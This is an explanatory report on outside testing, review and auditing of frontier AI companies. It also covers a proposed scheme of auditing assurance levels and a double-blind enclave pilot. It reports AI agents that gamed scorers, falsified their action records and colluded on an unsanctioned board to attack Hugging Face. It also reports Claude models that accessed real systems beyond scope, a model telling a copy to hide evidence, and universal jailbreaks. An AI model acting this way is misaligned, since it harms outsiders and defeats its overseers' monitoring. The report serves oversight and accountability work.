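- It refuses some of the tasks, which hides what it can do.
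- It has seen the answers in its training data, or finds them online during the test.
- The task itself is faulty, for example because a file is missing or the scoring is unfair.
- The model sandbags because it recognises the test.

METR had already had to correct for shortcuts when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.4. It first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from exploiting the test. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such corrections openly, and METR did so a month later by giving all three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

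### AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards

AISI tested both the hacking ability of GPT-5.5 and the safeguards meant to contain it. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI thought this might mean the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but noted that the simulation lacked many defences that real networks have. The model failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

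OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.5 to the general public, which made its safeguards especially important. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards for many different forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then made several updates, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

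OpenAI released the model anyway. Other outside red-teamers had tested the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak those testers had found and verified. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but it does not show how long a skilled team would need to find a new one.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards were good enough. The article accepts that they may have been, and that monitoring and account bans add protection. It objects that OpenAI made the final decision alone and had no obligation to listen to the evaluators.

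Testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, gives some reason for doubt. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then tried to fix them. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the ones AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

AISI's testers could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they could immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. Real attackers don't have this information, so they would probably need longer to get past the filters. But the repeated failures suggest that one round of repairs was unlikely to have fixed the problem in GPT-5.5.

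### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety work. Outsiders add specialist knowledge, independent methods and a fresh view. Evaluations by AISI and METR support this. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and AISI's experts still found more. OpenAI's own test scores made it easier for METR to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol.

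A company can treat complementary testing as finished whenever it likes. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could check the repairs, and nothing in the arrangement prevented it.

Developers also argue that confidentiality keeps details of jailbreaks from attackers and encourages companies to share more with evaluators by protecting their trade secrets. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need. METR agrees that companies should be able to share technical details in confidence, and considers it very reasonable for them to check a report for accidental disclosures.

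OpenAI's contracts restrict evaluators more than these reasons require. In excerpts published in November 2025, confidential information includes everything an unreleased model produces, the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement. Evaluators need written approval before they publish, and the excerpts set no limit on the grounds for refusing it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

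METR reports that the review did not harm its conclusions, though OpenAI had to approve the post that says so. The GPT-5.5 system card shows that a company can disclose how serious a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it. But the card does not explain what the configuration problem was, or why AISI did not get a working version before the release, and confidentiality is a poorer excuse for these omissions than for withholding exploit details.

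The last argument is that the methods are too new for fixed rules. The Frontier Model Forum would rather let standards develop alongside the science, because few organisations are qualified and no technical standards exist yet. METR's three figures are good evidence for this view. Under a law that limited time horizons to 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed if the regulator counted cheating as failure, and failed if it excluded those attempts. METR also values being able to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

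The AISI case is different because requiring a company to give testers a working copy of the safeguards it is about to release does not depend on mature science. OpenAI itself favours some rules of this kind, recommending that future standards require evaluators to specify the system they tested, the budget they used and the checks they made on the result. Immature methods are therefore a good reason to avoid fixed numerical limits, but a weak reason to let each company decide the procedure.

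### Limits that evaluators report

Evaluators often have little time. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before its release, and later got only four of the five days agreed for testing Astra. Some evaluators get longer. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month with GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June, although they were attacking the model's safeguards, while SecureBio was measuring knowledge.

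Evaluators may also test a different model from the one customers get. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to rerun the tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio received several checkpoints and based its report on one that "was stated to be" representative of the launch version, which suggests it relied on OpenAI's assurance.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a first group of trusted organisations on 26 June. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%, so its safeguards let too much through. They rarely blocked harmless requests, 99% of which the model answered correctly.

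Evaluators can't always draw out a model's full ability. GPT-5.5 refused so many steps in one of SecureBio's tests that the score was hard to interpret. SecureBio also did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat the model's biology safeguards, so it could not judge how well they would hold up against a determined user. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a better-funded attacker might get more out of the model than AISI did.

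Testing how a model tends to behave is even harder. AISI found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but advises caution because it tried a limited range of situations and the model sometimes recognised it was being tested.

METR focused on the model's ability, which it regards as the more important limit on catastrophic risk for now, but also considered the misbehaviour that OpenAI had reported from inside the company. In one incident, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves less, METR may become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether that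 had happened, and METR considers this impossible in a traditional test before release.

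## How outsiders review risk reports and investigate incidents

An evaluator who tests a finished model for a week or two cannot see how the company's staff use it, what the company's monitoring misses, or whether a risk rating follows from the evidence. Since October 2025, companies have voluntarily given METR access to some of this information as it reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk, assessed the internal use of models at four companies, and helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents.

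### Reviewing a company's argument

METR judges a risk report's conclusion separately from its reasoning, because a company can reach a correct conclusion through flawed reasoning.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR the draft with and without redactions, so METR knew what the public version would leave out. METR agreed with the conclusion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve some parts.

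METR (2026) was far more critical in May, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that this model, or any less capable one it had made, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It had relied partly on an employee survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a survey that small.

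METR's other main objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. A company that watches only for full automation would miss that stage.

If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. This is decent evidence, since many people had used the model by then, but Anthropic did not have it at release. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report, and in its updated review it still held that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

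### The November review and its redactions

METR's terms have varied between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the review as challenging Anthropic's methods but still affirming that the risk is low.

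METR had much more information when it reviewed the same report's section on automated research. Over 11 weeks, it saw internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and a private version of the risk report, and it interviewed staff. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR received much more access than it had expected, though the access was not unrestricted.

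The disagreement was about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of development. By the time the pace doubles, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up development considerably but estimated that the pace had less than doubled.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) accepts Anthropic's main conclusion, that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been less certain in private. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low,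 but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

No one can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. More seriously, Anthropic's public version left out its doubt about the one number that determines whether stronger protections are due.

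METR published a second document on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports some of the evidence, including that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI.

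Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model also told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. METR gathered these answers through interviews and informal polls, which have some of the weaknesses it had criticised in May. The gain for the company as a whole was only twofold, which suggests that such answers are a poor guide to the overall pace.

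Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

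Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to develop AI faster. The second reason is serious because a faster race would increase the risk METR was assessing. Withholding details for commercial reasons protects only the company, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies to which passage.

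In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the assessment, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. METR officially described this only as plausible for the July models.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In a review, the company chooses the claims and the outsider checks them. METR chose its own question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It investigated whether AI agents working inside a company could deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

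The companies answered questionnaires and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their chains of thought. They also shared non-public information, such as how staff used the models. METR tested the models, analysed the answers and wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own summary, each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

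METR organised its findings as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity:

- "Means" covers the harmful actions an agent is able to take. METR found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts.
- "Motive" covers the reasons an agent might try. On hard tasks, agents often broke the limits they had been given and acted deceptively.
- "Opportunity" depends on the company's controls. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses "YOLO mode" under this heading, a common name for letting an agent act without asking a person to approve each step.

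According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. METR had not found one running. METR staff also stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, and METR reports new weaknesses in both. Someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined them for the OpenAI test.

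METR warns that it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability. Each company approved the evidence, which gave it some influence over how well readers could check METR's conclusions, even though it did not control the wording. METR wants every developer to undergo such assessments periodically.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment, but used an estimated $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

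*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 later took part in an attack. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

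The investigators traced the behaviour to impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the way the instructions require. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and divided the work among themselves on the message board. The attack grew out of this effort. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined it anyway.

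Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read them, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined. All were small experiments that were easy to spot, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other security-critical systems.

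The investigators relied on AI agents for most of their reading because they had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not have read them all in the time available. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so they may have described its conduct too favorably.

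Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they cannot rule it out. They checked its work by hand where they could, but had to rely substantially on its judgment. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the agents acted as they did, which depends on interpreting long passages of reasoning.

Return visits also gave the investigators better evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger one. To test the new set, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity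 on the board.

### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI agreed to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they cooperated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators therefore could not examine the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problems.

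The day before this agreement, METR had published a proposal for what a thorough investigation should cover. Investigators would establish the basic facts, then examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI left out the last three questions. The Decoder describes the access METR thinks investigators need, much of which was missing at OpenAI.

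| Access in METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the research model |
| Read complete records of the incident | About 1,300 records, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
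| Retrain without some of the data to find the cause (for the most thorough investigations) | Outside the agreed scope |

METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did so within about six weeks of the attack. It explains fairly well what happened, but it provides much less evidence about whether the same thing will happen again, because that depends on the training, which the investigators did not study.

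OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

A less visible influence was the investigators' concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. An investigator with a legal right of entry would feel less of it.

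### Tests that reached real systems

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 in which a safety test harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet.

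Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after an automated search of about 141,000 records. That search missed a set of records, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, while it was assembling material for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents as well.

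The configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they acted as they did there. Mowshowitz reprints criticisms of Anthropic, including that it told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the mistake rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim.

Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in a test by the UK's AISI is harder to blame on an accidental internet connection, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for a hacking exercise. The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were also switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Nine runs in one exercise are weak evidence of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere.

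AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has strengthened the isolation of its test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that involve internet access. It now monitors web-search tests in real time if they still need a connection. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training served a similar purpose. These changes make an accident less likely, but tests in a sealed environment cannot show how a model would behave with the internet access that many customers give it.

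## The proposal for a profession of AI auditors with set levels of assurance

METR negotiated different terms for each of its reviews, and readers had to work out how far to rely on each conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want to replace these one-off arrangements with a profession of private auditors. The auditors would work to common standards under public oversight and state how far others can rely on each conclusion.

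Much of the evidence on safety has to stay confidential, and the companies that hold it want to release their models, so Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. They also expect audits to benefit careful companies commercially by helping customers distinguish them from careless ones, which can make the same safety claims at lower cost.

### What the auditors would examine

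The auditor would verify a company's specific claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. This work would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files
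- failures of information security, including theft of a model or of users' data
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident that involved a frontier system and did very significant harm. They left out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, because they wanted risks that an auditor can link directly to what one company does. The fourth category goes further than most existing rules. Company policies cover it only in part, and California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not cover it at all.

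The auditor mainly assesses the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which readers take a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. For example, an auditor might approve the flagship product while a riskier research model runs inside the company. A result may no longer hold after the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Even the best filters on a public product offer no protection if a thief copies the model from a poorly guarded training system and runs it without them.

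The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's products would not have covered that model.

Auditors would also examine computing hardware and governance. Unexplained use of computing power may indicate an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a document, and under what pressure, helps auditors decide how much to trust it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a standard method for combining these different kinds of evidence into a single assessment of a company's risk, and they call for research on it.

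### Four levels, applied to one claim

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, which is different from how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues list the evidence an auditor needs at each level. From that list, one can work out what it would take to check a company's claim that "our monitoring covers all internal use of agents", although they do not discuss this claim themselves. The word "all" makes the claim hard to check, since a single unmonitored agent would prove it false.

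**AAL-1 (limited assurance).** The auditor studies one system for a few weeks, or at most a few months. The company lets the auditor query several versions of the model, read the chain of thought, switch safety filters on and off, and interview key staff. It also supplies an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements. The auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them.

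To check the monitoring claim, the auditor would read the policy, ask the responsible staff which tools it covers, and perhaps make a test agent misbehave to see whether anyone notices. The auditor could then conclude that the monitoring of this one system showed no glaring gaps during those weeks, but would have only the company's assurance that the word "all" in the claim is accurate.

An **AAL-2** audit (moderate assurance) takes months and extends to the company's wider practices. The auditor gets grey-box access, a partial view of the model's internals, and receives samples of logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and information about past incidents. The auditor also interviews the safety, security, policy and product teams, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model under audit is the one in use, relying mainly on this direct evidence.

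To check the monitoring, the auditor could pick a sample of agent sessions from the computing records and look for each one in the monitoring logs. The auditor could also interview engineers, who might reveal that they sometimes run agents outside the approved tools. If every sampled session appeared in the logs, the auditor could vouch for the monitoring of the teams and dates in the sample.

The auditor would still assume that the sample was representative and that the company was not hiding anything. Even an honest company may overlook some of its records, as Anthropic did when it first searched for incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

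At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, a lead auditor stays for several years and brings in specialists. The auditor can examine every model, process and decision, and watches major decisions as the company makes them. Automated tools report changes in the models and in the use of computing power. The auditor also relies on compute accounting, which means tracking the company's computing power closely enough to confirm that it was used as the company says.

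The auditor could now match computing use against the monitoring logs across the whole company, and would learn promptly when a team adopted a new agent tool. This would expose most corner-cutting. But the example conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for this level rules out only undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A single agent uses far less computing power than a large training run, so an auditor who ignored small jobs could miss the one agent that matters. The auditor must also assume that the tracking tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

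At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditor allows for the possibility that a company with ample resources is actively trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams work continuously and inspect data centres without warning. Chips provide cryptographic proof of what they are running, logs reveal any tampering, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

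To test the monitoring claim, the auditors would compare the chips' own records with the monitoring logs, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and attack the verification system themselves. These checks should reveal even fairly small hidden jobs. Only at this level could an auditor say "all" with much confidence, and an unknown method of evasion could still defeat the checks.

Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026, and describe the costs as very uncertain:

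| Level | Length of work | Rough cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of the time at AAL-1 because even the strongest assessments looked at a particular system for a limited period and relied heavily on what the company told the assessor. Some other professions would not call such an assessment an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

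Work since then has moved somewhat closer to AAL-2. METR's 11-week review of Anthropic's claims about automated research went much deeper than a short test through a public interface, but it covered one set of claims, so it could not support a conclusion about the whole company.

The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend on techniques that are not ready. Compute accounting is technically difficult, and auditors still lack reliable cryptographic records of how a company trained a model and what its chips have run. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. The dates in the table assume large investments begin soon.

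### Conclusions that expire

Because companies keep changing their systems, auditors would list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if any condition was no longer met. For example, an auditor might approve the monitoring only for a list of agent tools. If a team then adopted an unlisted tool, the company could no longer cite the conclusion.

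Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check fast-changing parts of a company and its products more often than slow-changing ones. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated tools to continuously monitor the product's behaviour and settings.

Automatic expiry still depends on someone noticing the change. An auditor at AAL-1 has usually left by then, so the conclusion may lapse without anyone outside the company knowing. Expiry works much better at the higher levels, where the auditor can still see the systems.

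### Accreditation and the auditor of auditors

An accreditation programme would certify auditors by tier and specialty. Few organisations know enough about biology, computer security and corporate governance to audit a whole company alone, so a lead auditor could hire specialists and take responsibility for their work. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to companies, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

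Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues chose a nonprofit because they expect it to adapt as quickly as the private sector.

At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the full, unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. Readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic had no way to check the redacted evidence, a problem METR could not solve. An overseer could help by reading such evidence on the public's behalf and reporting whether it supported the conclusion.

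The proposal would also strengthen auditors' position. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Disputes would go to an independent arbiter.

None of this obliges a company to hire an auditor. Laws could, but Brundage also expects market pressure. He told Fortune (2026) that large customers may demand audits before they buy, and that insurers may require them before covering AI companies or businesses that depend on AI. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when an audit is wrong. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, also has an interest in the proposal. It donated to AVERI, the institute Brundage runs, and employs two of his co-authors. Other co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could become auditors under the scheme.

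### The pilot with Google DeepMind

Deep access is possible only if both sides can protect their secrets. AVERI tested one way to do this with Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026. Brundage had explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute would run pilots to get the practice started but did not intend to become an auditor itself.

The pilot dealt with a conflict between keeping an evaluator's test questions secret and keeping a company's model secret. When an evaluator sends test questions through a company's interface, the company can see them, and they may end up in the training data of its next model, which could then score well because it had seen them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which companies guard closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical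 report on the pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

The partners used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that the operator of the data centre can't read it. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. The method works as follows:

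1. One party starts the enclave. The chips produce a signed digital fingerprint of the software running there, and each side compares it with the software it expects.
2. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both in encrypted form.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided that a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
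4. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties chose beforehand.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google described on its release in 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in the local context.

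Google DeepMind's account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the answers either. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AISI, in 2024, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

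The public learned nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini is. According to MINT Research, which read AVERI's own account, AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. Trask and colleagues did publish findings about the method. They put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, citing earlier measurements of the chip, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

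They also disclose three weaknesses. Google could not easily remove its proprietary code from the model's software, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. And Google's own services signed and checked the proof that the enclave was genuine.

The last weakness matters most because an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not conspiring against its users. In this pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model and took part in the verification. The arrangement protects well against questions leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a company that means to cheat, which is the case AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to address.

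The pilot was also narrower than an AAL-1 audit, judging by the published accounts. AVERI examined one model's answers, and the accounts mention no staff interviews or review of Google's internal decisions. The model fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many. An enclave of this kind would not help much in checking the claim about monitoring agents, because that depends on what happens elsewhere in the company. Still, the pilot weakens a common argument against outside testing, that a company must either hand over its model or see the evaluator's questions.

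Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work, according to MINT Research. The institute refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

### Objections and replies

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a commentary on AVERI's launch, points out that no standards exist for auditing the safety and security of AI. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditors need meaningful standards and that companies need strong incentives to meet them. They would start with what already exists, including companies' own policies, laws and emerging industry practice.

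This is enough to check the claim about monitoring, which is true or false under any standard, but it helps much less in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons before applying it to Opus 5.5, and an auditor relying only on the company's policy would have had to accept the new wording. At first, auditors could show whether companies keep their promises but would have little basis for judging whether those promises are good enough.

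Detailed standards carry the opposite risk, that auditors will tick boxes and miss the real problem. Brundage and colleagues point to this problem in financial auditing, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a company certify itself. They would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an audit when something looks wrong. They also want auditors to borrow from penetration testing, in which hired hackers search for weaknesses that are not on any checklist.

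That freedom makes audits harder to compare. Two auditors could easily differ over how to count cheating, for example, a choice that greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. An overseer could require auditors to disclose such choices, but would need considerable expertise to judge them.

There may also be too few auditors. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes outside evaluators as often short of resources and poorly informed about how companies develop their models. Brundage and colleagues propose bringing in specialists from other fields, letting several organisations share an audit, and automating as much as possible. These measures could plausibly supply enough auditors for AAL-1 and perhaps AAL-2.

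Finding enough people for AAL-4 looks harder. That level needs several teams with no shared dependencies, but nearly everyone with the right skills has some tie to the AI companies. Waiting periods between jobs would protect independence but further reduce the number of available auditors. Automation would help, but people would still have to check its output, as the investigators at OpenAI did.

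The objection that audits will give false reassurance is the hardest to answer, because the tests are weak. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the proposal, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less accurate when evaluating many interacting agents instead of one model. An auditor who examines a whole company faces more of this difficulty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research added that it is very hard to show that results apply outside the test settings.

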